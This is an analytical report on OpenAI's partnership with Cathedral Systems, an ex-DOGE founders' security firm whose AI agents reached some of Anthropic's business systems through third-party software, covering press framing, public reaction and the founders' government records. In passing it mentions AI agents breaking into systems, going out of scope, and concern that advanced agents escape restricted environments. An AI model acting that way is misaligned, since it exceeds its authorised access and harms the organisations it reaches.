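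The evidence supports saying that Cathedral got into some of Anthropic's business systems through other companies' software. Saying only that it "hacked Anthropic" may lead some readers to think it got hold of Claude. Anthropic denies this, and nothing reported from Cathedral's draft suggests otherwise.

A draft report that one newspaper has seen is decent evidence of what Cathedral was claiming in October, though the draft could still have changed before publication. It can't prove that the agents got in without much human help, or that the researchers looked at as little data as Cathedral maintains. Reporters and an invited reviewer can judge whether the draft is plausible, but they would need the logs to check it. Anthropic's confirmation establishes the access without relying on Cathedral's word. It doesn't support the larger claim about national security, which would need evidence that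 an intruder could have gone on from the business systems to something much more valuable.

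## How news outlets reported the partnership

Most outlets that covered OpenAI's announcement treated it as routine security news. Of eight articles from 3 and 4 November, only Wright's Gizmodo article has DOGE in its headline, and only that headline uses the word "hires".

The eight articles come from general news searches and are not a representative sample, so they can't show what share of all coverage framed the partnership as Gizmodo did. The searches found no article on the partnership from Reuters, Bloomberg, Axios, Politico, The Verge, Wired or The Register, though a search for each outlet by name might find one. They did not cover AI newsletters. Headlines show what editors chose to emphasize and are not evidence of what readers thought.

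Hale (2026) led with the larger bug bounties in *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient*, on the technology site TechRadar. Ticong, on eSecurity Planet, covered the sprint and the bounties together. EconoTimes covered the sprint alongside Reuters's report on warnings from OpenAI's staff. webindia123 carried a story from the Indian news agency ANI, *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence* (2026). In China, 钛媒体 ran a short notice, *OpenAI与Cathedral Systems达成网络安全合作* (roughly, "OpenAI and Cathedral Systems reach cybersecurity cooperation"). 东方财富网 (2026) and 新浪网 (2026) published nearly the same text under the same headline.

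| Outlet | Headline | What leads the story | DOGE? | Anthropic? | Words for the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| webindia123 (ANI), 3 Nov | "OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence" | The partnership | No | No | "has partnered with" |
| 钛媒体, 东方财富网 and 新浪网, 3 Nov | "OpenAI and Cathedral Systems reach cybersecurity cooperation" (translated) | The partnership, then a $1 billion subsidy | No | No | "reached cooperation" |
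| TechRadar (Hale), 3 Nov | "… OpenAI is raising its bug bounty rewards for security researchers …" | Bounty rewards | Not in headline or summary | Not in headline or summary | None in headline or summary |
| Gizmodo (Wright), 3 Nov | "OpenAI Hires DOGE Alumni Who Hacked Into Anthropic to Strengthen Security" | The founders' DOGE past | Yes, in the headline | Yes, in the headline | "hires" in the headline; "teaming up with" and "partnering with" in the text |
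| EconoTimes, 3 Nov | "OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings" | The sprint and the staff warnings | No | Only over its plans to sell shares | "will work with" |
| eSecurity Planet (Ticong), 4 Nov | "OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties" | The sprint and the bounties | Not in headline or summary | Not in headline or summary | A sprint "with outside researchers" |

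### The first reports

News outlets picked up the DOGE connection fairly late. ANI published its story about 14 hours before Gizmodo did, and the Chinese notices appeared within three hours of ANI's. ANI's story and the Chinese notices stayed close to what the two companies had published.

ANI calls Cathedral a "cybersecurity research firm" and identifies Gavin Kliger only as its chief executive and co-founder. It repeats his praise for OpenAI without mentioning that he had recently worked for the government. The headline refers to "security firms", but the story names only one. The plural probably comes from Kliger's remark about "outside security firms". ANI also describes the work slightly more broadly than OpenAI or Kliger did. It says Cathedral's researchers will "develop ways to address potential threats", while OpenAI wrote only about challenging its defences and Kliger only about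 testing fixes.

According to the two-sentence Chinese notices, the companies will jointly identify flaws, verify fixes and strengthen protection. Kliger's statement lists the same three tasks in the same order, while OpenAI's own sentence about Cathedral lists different ones. The notices therefore presented a line from a promotional quote as the content of the agreement.

The second sentence is about OpenAI restating its promise of $1 billion in subsidies over six months to help front-line security workers get and use its AI. ANI explains that the money belongs to Daybreak, a separate OpenAI programme that gives trusted security professionals access to the company's advanced cyber models. The Chinese notices leave that out, so a hurried reader could easily mistake the $1 billion for part of the Cathedral deal. None of the reports suggests that Cathedral will get any of it.

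东方财富网 credits the notice to Cailianshe, a financial newswire, and links the word for "cybersecurity" to one of its own market pages. Its readers are mostly investors, who are probably more interested in a billion-dollar subsidy than in an American founder's former employer. 新浪网 credits Jiemian News, another Chinese outlet. The three notices appeared within eight minutes of each other in almost identical words, so they amount to one account of the announcement.

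### Bounties and staff warnings

TechRadar and eSecurity Planet both write for people who work with technology. Some of those readers could earn a bounty, while only one firm has the partnership, so it was sensible to put the rewards in the headline. That choice doesn't necessarily mean either site was playing down Cathedral's background.

Ticong also reported the new maximum reward, which two of the previous day's reports lacked. EconoTimes wrote that OpenAI had not stated the new amounts or when they would take effect, and Wright had to guess. Both reports seem to rely on OpenAI's announcement alone, at least for the bounties, although it linked to a companion post with the details.

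EconoTimes links the sprint and the staff warnings with the word "as" in its headline, but the article dates each event separately and does not claim that one caused the other. It also cites Reuters's sources, who said security had lagged because more controls could take up engineers' time, slow the work and complicate OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to go public. This is the article's only mention of Anthropic, and it is unrelated to Cathedral's test.

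Some evidence supports connecting the two stories. The Deccan Chronicle notes beneath its photograph that two people familiar with the matter told Reuters OpenAI had begun to change its strategy to deal with security problems. A new sprint with outside testers would fit that change, but so would work with many other security firms.

Three of the outlets gave different backgrounds for the announcement. EconoTimes cited the staff warnings. ANI wrote of growing concern that advanced AI agents can find ways around restricted environments. Wright cited October's flaws in PHP and described a "Y2K-like moment of panic" in which OpenAI launched a campaign called "patch the planet" to fix popular software. Each is a plausible reason for a company to test its defences, and OpenAI may have had all three in mind. A reader of only one of these articles would get a rather narrow idea of why OpenAI acted.

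### Inside Gizmodo's article

Wright's text is more cautious than its headline. In the opening paragraph, Wright describes OpenAI as "teaming up with" Cathedral, and later as "partnering" with the firm. Wright says Cathedral is known for "reportedly" hacking Anthropic and immediately explains that this happened under Anthropic's bug bounty. The headline omits both "reportedly" and the bounty. Editors often write headlines, so the wording may not be Wright's.

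The article draws almost entirely on material that was already public. Wright relies on OpenAI's post for the partnership, on the Washington Post and a reply on X by Anthropic's Logan Graham for the October test, and on Reuters's July report for Cathedral's military plans. Details of the founders' careers come from their LinkedIn pages, a press release on the Thiel Fellowship, a university news page and an old Wall Street Journal story. This is normal for a three-minute news item, and Wright links to the sources, so they are easy to check. But the article is not independent evidence about the partnership, because everything in it about what Cathedral will do for OpenAI comes from OpenAI.

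Wright mentions asking OpenAI one question, about the size of the bounty increase. Gizmodo doesn't report asking whether OpenAI is paying Cathedral, whether the founders will do any of the testing, or whether the break-in at Anthropic influenced the choice, all of which bear on the headline. It also doesn't report contacting Cathedral or Anthropic.

One of the article's eight paragraphs describes the partnership, and the last two are about the founders. The final paragraph, the longest, covers Luke Farritor's papyrus prize and Marko Elez's departure from DOGE over racist posts. Wright quotes one of the posts, as well as Elon Musk's explanation for taking Elez back: "To err is human, to forgive divine." Wright correctly writes that Elez resigned, but calls him "the fired staffer" in the next sentence.

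Some of these details are relevant, because a company that lets outsiders probe its defences has to trust them, and the past conduct of the people in charge bears on that trust. But Wright doesn't make that connection, and the details read more like colour than an argument about vetting.

Wright mentions that Kliger was the Pentagon's chief data officer but not that the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic while Kliger held that job. According to Reuters's sources, Kliger took part in the dispute. This is more relevant than the papyrus to a story about a firm that broke into Anthropic and then began working with its rival.

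### "Hires DOGE alumni who hacked"

The headline's use of "hires" with "DOGE alumni" wrongly suggests that OpenAI gave these people jobs. OpenAI refers to the testers as Cathedral's researchers, and none of the eight articles reports that a founder has joined OpenAI's staff. "Hires" may well be right in the sense of paying a firm to do some work, but OpenAI has not disclosed a fee. "OpenAI hires Cathedral" would have made that meaning clearer.

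On 3 November, the same day as Gizmodo's article, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role* that Driscoll was joining the company, so "hires" was accurate in that headline. Anyone who saw both headlines that day could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI had hired five former officials, when the reports supported only one.

OpenAI's preferred verb, "partnering," is also not neutral, because it makes what may be an ordinary paid contract sound like a venture between equals. ANI repeated the word without comment. EconoTimes's "will work with" is the safest published wording because it is true whether or not the work is paid.

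"DOGE alumni" accurately describes Cathedral's four founders. But OpenAI announced that it would work with the company's researchers, and a company that has raised $160 million probably employs more than four people. Nobody has published the names of the sprint's participants.

The words "who hacked" raise the same problem. Reports on the October test credit Cathedral's researchers and AI agents but don't name the individuals who ran it. For the headline to be literally true, the same people must have worked for DOGE, carried out the test of Anthropic and been engaged by OpenAI. That is possible, since Kliger and Farritor are both engineers and founders of young companies often do much of the technical work themselves, but the published evidence establishes only that they worked for DOGE.

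"Hacked" is technically fair, since Anthropic confirmed the access, but "into Anthropic" is broad for a set of business systems reached through other companies' software. Many readers will also take the whole phrase to mean that OpenAI wanted these people because of what they had done to its rival. That is a reasonable guess, since the events came a week apart, but OpenAI has not given it as a reason.

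The last three words, "to Strengthen Security", correctly describe OpenAI's stated purpose. Readers could also take them to describe the purpose of the hacking, and Cathedral would presumably agree that the hacking had that purpose.

Gizmodo could have run an accurate headline with the same number of words, such as "OpenAI to Work With Ex-DOGE Staffers' Firm That Breached Anthropic Systems", and kept everything that made the story interesting.

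### The DOGE label since July

Reporters were using the DOGE label well before Cathedral tested Anthropic. The first report on Cathedral's fundraising had "Ex-DOGE Engineers" in its headline, and Reuters used "DOGE alumni" when it revealed the company's name on 22 July. Outlets that picked up the Reuters story mostly kept the label. Pakistan's Dunya News ran *Ex-DOGE staff launch AI military cyber startup valued at $1.4 billion* (2026), and Constantin's July article on The Next Web used "Four former DOGE staffers".

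ExecutiveBiz, which covers companies that sell to the federal government, was an exception. Its headline, *Cyber Startup Cathedral Raises $160M at $1.4B Valuation* (Edwards, 2026), doesn't mention DOGE, which appears only in the summary underneath. Its readers might want to know about a new competitor regardless of who founded it.

For everyone else, the label was a sensible shorthand in July. Cathedral had no known product and no published results, and most people didn't recognize its name. Apart from its unusually high valuation, its founders' time at DOGE was the main thing that distinguished it from other security start-ups.

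The October coverage varied more. Gizmodo and the Chinese site Phoenix kept the founders' DOGE past in their headlines. The French trade site Le Monde Informatique left it out and wrote only of AI agents reaching Anthropic's internal data. Tangermann, on Futurism, put "Elon Musk-Linked Startup" in the headline and "DOGE-linked" in the summary. The link to Musk is loose, consisting of the founders' time at DOGE and Farritor's and Elez's earlier jobs at Musk's companies. The funding reports name other lead investors in Cathedral, though many readers would take "Musk-linked" to mean that Musk had put money into it.

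The October headlines were also more careful about the break-in. Gizmodo wrote that the start-up "claims" it hacked Anthropic, and Futurism wrote that the start-up "says" its agents did. By 3 November Gizmodo had dropped "claims", which was defensible because Anthropic had confirmed the access. But the new headline also attributed the hacking to the founders instead of the company, and no new reporting supported that change.

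Hacktron, the firm that got into OpenAI employees' accounts in September, was covered differently from Cathedral. CBS News called its researchers "3 guys" in the headline. When OpenAI later began working with them, EconoTimes ran the headline "OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services", which left out the break-in that an editor could have emphasized. The contrast doesn't prove that anyone treated Cathedral unfairly, because different outlets wrote these stories and a famous, divisive former employer is news in a way that an unknown one isn't. But it does suggest that Gizmodo's headline stood out more because of DOGE than because of the hacking.

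The "military" label faded from the coverage, while the DOGE label persisted. In July, Reuters, Dunya News and The Next Web all had "military" in their headlines. The Next Web's page summary stated as fact that Cathedral "builds" offensive and defensive tools for the US military, though Reuters had reported only plans, citing unnamed sources. None of the November headlines mentions the military, and Wright brings it up only in the sixth paragraph. The military label is arguably more important than the DOGE one for judging the partnership. The founders had left DOGE by then, but if Reuters's sources are right, a company that intends to run offensive cyber operations for the government will be looking for ways into OpenAI.

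## Responses from the public, politicians and security specialists

Almost nobody outside the two companies seems to have commented on the partnership in the days after OpenAI announced it. Seven news searches, including one for responses from US senators and one for posts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, found no named outsider who praised or condemned it. The searches did not cover statements from trade unions or from the advocacy groups that had opposed DOGE, so those organizations may have commented. News searches also miss most social media posts.

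### Kliger's praise and Wright's doubts

The searches found only one named supporter, Gavin Kliger, Cathedral's chief executive. In a statement that OpenAI published with its announcement, he argued on grounds of competence that OpenAI would bring "their models and security expertise" and Cathedral would bring its research. The argument is sensible enough, but Kliger is an interested party rather than an independent specialist.

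The closest thing to criticism is Wright's news report, which calls Cathedral "shadowy" and says OpenAI "needs all the help it can get" against hackers. The word "shadowy" raises a question of trust, since Cathedral tells the public so little about itself that it is hard to judge. The remark about hackers concerns OpenAI's own competence and, if anything, supports bringing in outsiders. Wright quotes no security researcher, politician or OpenAI employee who objected to the partnership.

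Gizmodo's headline also alludes to rivalry and politics, but the searches found no named outsider who discussed either. A critic could argue that OpenAI rewarded a firm for embarrassing Anthropic, and did so a week after Anthropic complained that the firm had broken its rules. A defender could reply that security firms normally win clients by showing what they can break into, as Hacktron did with OpenAI.

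A critic could object on political grounds to OpenAI lending its name to people who took part in DOGE's cuts, and a defender could answer that the founders' politics don't affect whether their firm can find software flaws. These arguments aren't evidence of a public reaction unless someone has made them.

### Reactions to earlier events

Several people commented on Cathedral or DOGE before 2 November, so their remarks are not responses to the partnership. On 29 October the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, called the entry into Anthropic's Slack the "scariest hack" among the recent ones. He described the intruders as red teamers, people who attack a system to test it, and said that red teamers and other well-meaning hackers were behind most of the important recent break-ins. He was worried about Slack itself. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic both build mainly on it, and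 he hoped Anthropic would drop it before there was a disaster.

That could be an argument for the partnership, because a firm that has reached one AI company's Slack might know where to look in another's. Mowshowitz didn't make this argument, and he was writing four days before OpenAI announced anything.

In February 2025, Johnson (2025) reported in *Cybersecurity, government experts are aghast at security failures in DOGE takeover* that experts thought Musk's takeover of key government systems through DOGE ignored decades of laws, regulations and procedures. Anthropic made a similar complaint about Cathedral in October, that capable people had gone beyond what the rules allowed. The similarity may be part of why the DOGE label sounds so damning in a story about security. But the experts were discussing a whole organisation, well over a year before Cathedral existed. Some might accept a test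 in which OpenAI sets the limits, while others might not want these founders near any sensitive system.

| Who | When | What they were responding to | Main point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts interviewed by Johnson | February 2025 | DOGE's takeover of government systems | Trust: DOGE ignored established rules |
| Logan Graham, Anthropic | October 2026 | The test of Anthropic | Trust: the method was "unusual and out of scope" |
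| Alex Stamos, Cognition | October 2026 | The test of Anthropic | Competence: Cathedral found a significant problem |
| Mowshowitz | 29 October 2026 | The test of Anthropic | Competence: AI companies rely too much on Slack |
| Gavin Kliger, Cathedral | 2 November 2026 | The partnership | Competence: the two companies' skills fit together |
| Wright | 3 November 2026 | The partnership | Trust: Cathedral is "shadowy" |

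### Why there was so little reaction

The timing probably limited the political response. OpenAI made its announcement on the Monday before the midterm elections, and Gizmodo published Wright's article the next day, while Americans were voting. Members of Congress who might have commented on DOGE's former staff were busy with their own races or their colleagues', and many of the reporters who would have asked them were busy covering those races.

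Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, welcomed the "relative quiet" of that week and guessed that the election had taken people's attention. He was referring to AI news in general, so this supports the explanation only indirectly. Cathedral does not appear in the contents list of his 5 November issue, which has 30 headings, nearly all with a short description. The two headings about hacking cover an AI model that could compromise the Firefox browser and the theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. A plan to test one company's defences was unlikely to draw as much attention as these stories.

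The election could explain a few days without much reaction, but it is a weaker explanation for a few weeks of silence. On 8 November, after the election, EconoTimes published an article on OpenAI's work with Hacktron, and its summary mentioned the Cathedral sprint only as a separate announcement. The summary would probably have mentioned a large controversy, though a one-minute news item is weak evidence. Congress may also be slow to respond because members elected in November do not take their seats until January 2027, and any new committee chairs who want to ask about Cathedral will have to wait until then.

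OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary Dan Driscoll also gave critics of its ties to government an easier target. On the evening of 2 November, Carter (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires ex-Army Secretary Dan Driscoll two months after Pentagon exit* that the company had created a new national security role for him. It is easy to see why a very senior official joining an AI company two months after leaving the Pentagon might raise questions. The objection to Cathedral takes longer to explain, because the founders work for a different company and OpenAI has disclosed few of the terms.

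Anthropic had its own reasons not to comment. It had just filed its S-1, the document a US company submits before selling shares to the public. Securities law restricts what companies may say around a share sale, and their lawyers tend to advise caution. Anthropic had also complained about Cathedral in October, and repeating the complaint would have reminded investors that outsiders had got into its business systems. These motives are a guess, but they would explain how the company could have strong feelings about the partnership and still not express them.

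### The backlash of March 2026

OpenAI had faced a much bigger reaction to its government work eight months earlier. On 27 February 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement with the Pentagon, hours after Anthropic's talks with the department collapsed over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Backlash Reveals New Pitfalls in Aligning With Trump* (2026) treated the backlash as a warning to companies about political allegiance as well as a dispute over AI.

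Altman spent part of that weekend answering questions on X. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he defended the agreement but admitted that the "optics don't look good". By Monday he had conceded that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI then revised the text to rule out domestic surveillance more explicitly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was still not satisfied and warned that secret agreements and technical promises had never been enough to restrain surveillance agencies.

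Many users left ChatGPT in anger, and a boycott campaign called QuitGPT urged people to give it up. Uninstalls of the app rose by 295% after OpenAI's Pentagon deal, to nearly four times the earlier number, according to daily.dev's *OpenAI robotics lead Caitlin Kalinowski quits in response to Pentagon deal*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. Claude climbed to the top of Apple's App Store.

Some OpenAI staff objected publicly. *U.S. Department of Defense partners with OpenAI to strengthen national security technology* (2026), an article in the student newspaper The Minaret, quotes a post by Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist at the company: "I personally don't think this deal is worth it." The article also reports a warning from experts that the line between defensive and offensive uses of AI can blur. That concern would apply at least as well to Cathedral if reports that it plans offensive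 cyber operations are right.

Caitlin Kalinowski went further and resigned on Saturday 7 March. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) describes her as a member of technical staff who worked on robotics and hardware. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s robotics chief quits over the Pentagon deal* (2026) describes her as the company's most senior hardware executive, with 16 months in the job. The descriptions are compatible, because AI companies often give quite senior people the title "member of technical staff".

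Kalinowski accepted that AI had an important role in national security. She said she objected to how OpenAI had acted, not to the people there. She wrote that the company had rushed out the announcement "without the guardrails defined", and called this "a governance concern first and foremost". Someone who shared that view could reasonably ask similar questions about Cathedral, since OpenAI announced the partnership without explaining how it would supervise the firm's researchers.

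In just over a week, the Pentagon deal had led to a consumer boycott, public dissent from staff, a resignation, an admission from the chief executive and a change to the contract. No comparable reaction to the Cathedral announcement is known. Much of the difference is due to the subject, because surveillance and autonomous weapons alarm far more people than a test of a company's own computers. The anger in March was also easy to act on, since ChatGPT users could delete the app, install Claude and feel they had taken a side. In November OpenAI's products stayed the same, and Altman held no public question session to keep the story going.

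Both episodes involve Kliger, whose appointment as chief data officer the Pentagon announced the day before Kalinowski resigned. People who gave up ChatGPT over the Pentagon deal would therefore have an obvious reason to dislike the partnership. There is no evidence that the boycott's organisers noticed the connection.

### Comments, uninstalls and polls

A saved copy of Wright's article shows no reader comments, but this is almost no evidence of how the public reacted. Someone may have saved it minutes after publication, and many people read news on sites where they never comment. Mowshowitz's newsletter shows that comment counts can mislead. Saved copies show 30 comments on the 29 October issue and 53 on the 5 November issue, in which he remarked on how quiet things were.

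Social media posts are a little more useful because they can show that somebody holds a view and why, but they can't show how common the view is. People choose whether to post, one person can post many times, and platforms tend to promote whatever provokes an argument. Twenty angry posts about DOGE and OpenAI could reflect a view held by millions or only by the people who wrote them.

Uninstalls are better evidence of strong feeling because they require action. But the 295% figure doesn't measure how many users left for good or kept using ChatGPT in a browser. Claude's App Store rank has a similar weakness, since a high rank reflects a burst of downloads, and some of the people who downloaded Claude surely kept ChatGPT too.

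A good poll would avoid most of these problems by asking a representative sample the same question. With a random sample of 1,000 adults, the margin of error is about three percentage points. Wright cites no poll. General surveys about DOGE or military uses of AI would be a poor substitute for one on the partnership, because someone can resent DOGE's layoffs and still want OpenAI to find its security flaws.

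Even a poll about Cathedral itself would need careful reading, because most people have probably never heard of the company and their answers would depend heavily on how the pollster described it. "An outside security firm" and "former DOGE staff who hacked Anthropic" each fairly describe part of the story, but they would almost certainly get different results.

The lack of public objections from OpenAI's staff is just as hard to interpret. In October, *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) drew on internal Slack messages to describe that dispute. The staff warnings that Reuters reported on 3 November went back about four years, so employees can be unhappy for a long time before the public reads about it. OpenAI's employees could be arguing about Cathedral on Slack now, or they could regard it as a routine contract and have no opinion.

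## The founders' government records and the question of access

OpenAI had to decide how far to trust Cathedral's founders before letting the firm test its defences, and their time in government is obvious evidence to consider. Critics associate "former DOGE staff" with young engineers who got into sensitive systems before anyone had vetted them properly. An investor may think of engineers who have worked fast on large, unfamiliar systems and who know government buyers. Cathedral still raised $160 million, as Constantin reported, though this doesn't show that the investors were paying for the founders' DOGE experience.

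Official findings are known about only one founder, Marko Elez. Reporters and campaigners have made serious allegations about another, Gavin Kliger. Nothing comparable is known about Luke Farritor or Jack Stein, and it would be unfair to hold Elez's record against the other three.

### Elez and the Treasury spreadsheet

Elez joined the Treasury on 21 January 2025 and resigned on 6 February. In those two weeks he gained access to systems at the Bureau of the Fiscal Service, which handles about 88% of federal payments. On 30 January he emailed a spreadsheet of payment information to two members of the DOGE team at another agency, the General Services Administration.

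The email became public in March 2025 through a lawsuit by New York and 18 other states over DOGE's access to Treasury data. According to CyberScoop's *DOGE staffer violated security policies at Treasury Department, court filing shows*, the bureau's chief privacy officer, David Ambrose, told the court that Elez had broken its policies by sending the file unencrypted and without prior approval. Ambrose called the names "low risk" because they were listed without Social Security numbers or birth dates.

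The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, later gave a fuller account in *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026). The report refers only to "employee B", but the email and the resignation date match Elez's. The file listed payments that the US Agency for International Development had made over three days to more than 350 people, including some of its own employees. A DOGE colleague at the Treasury had asked for the file and passed it to Elez. Elez's copy had a password, but he put the password in the same email, so anyone who could read the message could open the file.

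The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026) is milder. It credits the employee with trying to secure the file by adding the password and changing the file extension, though a new extension only disguises the file's type and doesn't protect its contents. Both watchdogs concluded that the employee broke the rules, but the inspector general found that the bureau's policy was contradictory about when this kind of data needed encryption and approval.

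They also faulted the bureau for giving Elez access before he had signed its security rules. Officials had assumed that anyone with a bureau laptop had already signed. On the day he resigned, they asked him to sign, but he never did. He also did not finish the required security training, which new users had 60 days to complete. The inspector general found that staff had followed the access procedures for 19 of 20 users, and the exception was apparently Elez.

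The bureau also mistakenly gave Elez the power to change data in one payment system, and corrected this the next day. He didn't log in to that system until 5 February, after the correction, and Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Staffer Broke Treasury Rules Transmitting Personal Data* reports that a later analysis found he had changed no payment data. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden wrote that the employee had access to the three payment systems "for over a year", but by GAO's dates, he had it for about a week.

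GAO also reported that Elez tried to connect a USB storage device to his bureau laptop, which blocked it. Connecting such a device didn't break the rules, and GAO couldn't establish what he wanted it for. GAO had asked him about the device, the email and his access, but had received no reply when it published its report in April 2026.

Trahan (2025) and two other House Democrats argued that sending the spreadsheet probably violated the Privacy Act, which limits how agencies share personal records. John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told reporters that the employee "promptly broke the law" (EPIC, 2026). Neither watchdog reached that conclusion, and no court is known to have ruled on it. The inspector general found no legal violations "that would constitute fraud", but that finding was about payments and doesn't settle the privacy question.

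Elez is not known to have faced any penalty. GAO recommended that the bureau hold the exit interview it had skipped, and the bureau replied that its exit procedures didn't apply to Treasury employees. The bureau accepted three of GAO's six recommendations and took no clear position on the other three. GAO is still examining DOGE's access to Treasury systems, and Warren and Wyden asked the Treasury for answers by 4 August 2026.

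### The posts and the resignation

Elez left the Treasury over posts on a deleted X account. He resigned the day The Wall Street Journal linked him to the account, which had posted "Normalize Indian hate" and, as Newsday (2025) reports, "I was racist before it was cool". NPR (2025) independently confirmed the posts from archived copies and got no reply from Elez.

Vice President JD Vance said he disagreed with the posts but that "stupid social media activity" should not "ruin a kid's life". Trump backed Vance. *Musk to rehire DOGE staffer with history of racist tweets* (Svitek, 2025) reports that Elon Musk polled X users on whether to bring Elez back and then, the day after Elez resigned, announced that he would. Fortune (2025) reported that by the end of March, Elez was working at the Department of Labor, which knew that four other agencies also employed him or had him on assignment.

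The administration forgave Elez for the posts rather than denying them. The posts could still matter to OpenAI, even though they aren't evidence that he would steal data or miss a software flaw. OpenAI's engineers are supposed to work alongside Cathedral's researchers, and an engineer of Indian descent could reasonably object to working with him. OpenAI hasn't said whether Elez will take part.

### Kliger's shares

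In April 2025, ProPublica reported that Kliger owned as much as $365,000 of shares in four companies that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could regulate. He was on assignment to the bureau at the time and helped oversee layoffs of more than 1,400 of its employees. In a formal complaint, the Campaign Legal Center (2025), a government ethics group, put his holdings at up to $715,000 in seven companies. This figure is higher because it includes every company on the bureau's list of prohibited holdings. Both figures are upper limits because federal disclosure forms use ranges.

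The more damaging allegation came in May, when a person familiar with the matter told ProPublica that the bureau's ethics lawyers had warned Kliger about the shares and advised him to stay out of any action that could benefit him. Days later, according to court records, he took part in the layoffs anyway, and the lawyers who had warned him were among those laid off. One expert called this a "pretty clear-cut violation" of the criminal conflict-of-interest law.

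The White House replied that Kliger "did not even manage" the layoffs and called the story "an outright lie", in a statement that ProPublica quotes. This doesn't fully answer the allegation, because the law covers officials who take a substantial part in a decision even if they aren't in charge of it, and the White House doesn't deny in the quoted words that he owned the shares.

Warren, Wyden and Reed raised the case with the Justice Department, the government's ethics office and several inspectors general. The Justice Department declined to comment when ProPublica asked about it. No charge or official finding against Kliger is known, and the Pentagon later made him its chief data officer. The appointment shows that the administration still trusted him, but not that anyone had investigated the complaint and cleared him.

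### Evidence of skill

Farritor's part in the Vesuvius Challenge, the contest to read a charred papyrus scroll, is the founders' best-known technical achievement. Scholars could check the result by trying to read the Greek, so it is good evidence that he can use AI to solve a hard problem when nobody knows the answer in advance. It provides little evidence of his skill in computer security, and even less of how careful he would be with a client's data.

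Kliger's work at Databricks and Elez's at Musk's companies suggest competence, but the test of Anthropic is much more direct evidence of what Cathedral can do, because Anthropic confirmed that the researchers got in. OpenAI could reasonably give that result more weight than the founders' CVs.

Elez's government service is weak evidence that he was fully vetted. The Treasury gave him an interim secret clearance the day after he started, based on fingerprint checks and a questionnaire, before his full background investigation. It classified his post as one whose holder could do "inestimable damage" to national security. He may have completed the process at a later agency, but a client shouldn't assume so.

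### The argument against access

The published objections to DOGE and to Cathedral's test can be put together into an argument against letting the firm into OpenAI's systems:

1. One founder mishandled personal data in government, so the firm may mishandle OpenAI's.
2. Cathedral reportedly plans to sell offensive cyber tools, so it could profit from the weaknesses it finds.
3. OpenAI announced the partnership seven days after the Anthropic test became public, which left too little time to vet the firm.
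4. OpenAI should therefore keep Cathedral out.

#### Handling of data

The Treasury email is weak evidence of bad intent, since Elez sent a file that a colleague had given him to two other government employees at their official addresses. It is better evidence of carelessness. He put the password in the same message as the locked file, which is an elementary mistake and a rather embarrassing one for a founder of a security company.

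Anthropic's complaint that Cathedral went out of scope and didn't disclose everything somewhat strengthens the worry, because the complaint is also about getting permission and keeping to it. But Cathedral says it followed good practice, and nobody has published the names of the people who ran that test, so Elez may have had no part in it.

The best reply is that OpenAI can decide how Cathedral works. In the *Affidavit of Joseph Gioeli* (2025), a senior official at the payments bureau explained that his colleagues had foreseen "insider threat risk" and required Elez to connect only through a bureau laptop. That laptop later blocked the USB device. The bureau's email filter didn't stop the spreadsheet because nobody had set it up to catch such messages to other federal agencies. So the technical limits worked where the bureau had applied them. OpenAI is also freer to impose limits than the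 bureau was, since no executive order requires it to open its systems.

#### A firm that may sell offensive tools

Conflict of interest is a harder problem. Someone who finds a way into OpenAI's systems can report it, keep it or sell it, and a firm that sells offensive operations has more use for an unreported flaw than a firm that only does defence. The temptation is greatest with third-party software, because a flaw in a sales tool that OpenAI uses may also give access to hundreds of other companies, including foreign ones that a military customer would like to reach.

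If ProPublica's source is right, ethics lawyers told Kliger that he had a conflict of interest and he went ahead anyway. A client that relies partly on Cathedral's chief executive to heed such warnings should want an explanation. Elez once worked at xAI, which competes with OpenAI, but such job histories are common in the industry and he has no known continuing tie to xAI.

There are decent answers. A rule against testers with offensive experience would exclude many of the best. Cathedral also hasn't confirmed its reported plan for an offensive business. And it says it told the software suppliers about the flaws it used against Anthropic, which a firm that wanted to hoard flaws would have had good reason to keep secret, although outsiders can't know whether it reported everything it found.

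A contract can require Cathedral to report every flaw and forbid it to use or sell any of them. These terms would be difficult to enforce, because if a government customer later got into a company's systems through the same sales tool, OpenAI would struggle to prove where the method came from.

#### Seven days

The Washington Post's story appeared on 26 October and OpenAI's announcement on 2 November. A week is very little time to check a firm's people, finances and other customers. The Treasury's experience shows the risks of rushing. The bureau gave Elez a copy of one payment system's source code a week after he was appointed, before he had signed its rules or finished his training.

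But the seven days are the time between two publications, and nobody has said when OpenAI and Cathedral began talking. Talks could have started in July, when Reuters revealed the company's name, or earlier in October. The sprint also hadn't begun on 2 November, so OpenAI may have continued vetting after the announcement.

An earlier start would weaken the charge of haste, but if the companies were already talking while Cathedral was testing Anthropic, people would want to know whether OpenAI knew about the test. There is no evidence that it did. The companies could address either suspicion by giving the date of their first contact.

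Some people may object more to the apparent reward for breaking a rival's rules than to the haste. OpenAI has a fairly strong defense against that objection. Security companies have long hired people who proved they could break in, and OpenAI did much the same with Hacktron. In that case, seven weeks passed between the first report of Hacktron's break-in and the announcement that the two would work together. That looks less hasty, and OpenAI had seen Hacktron's work on its own systems.

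### The safeguards that would decide it

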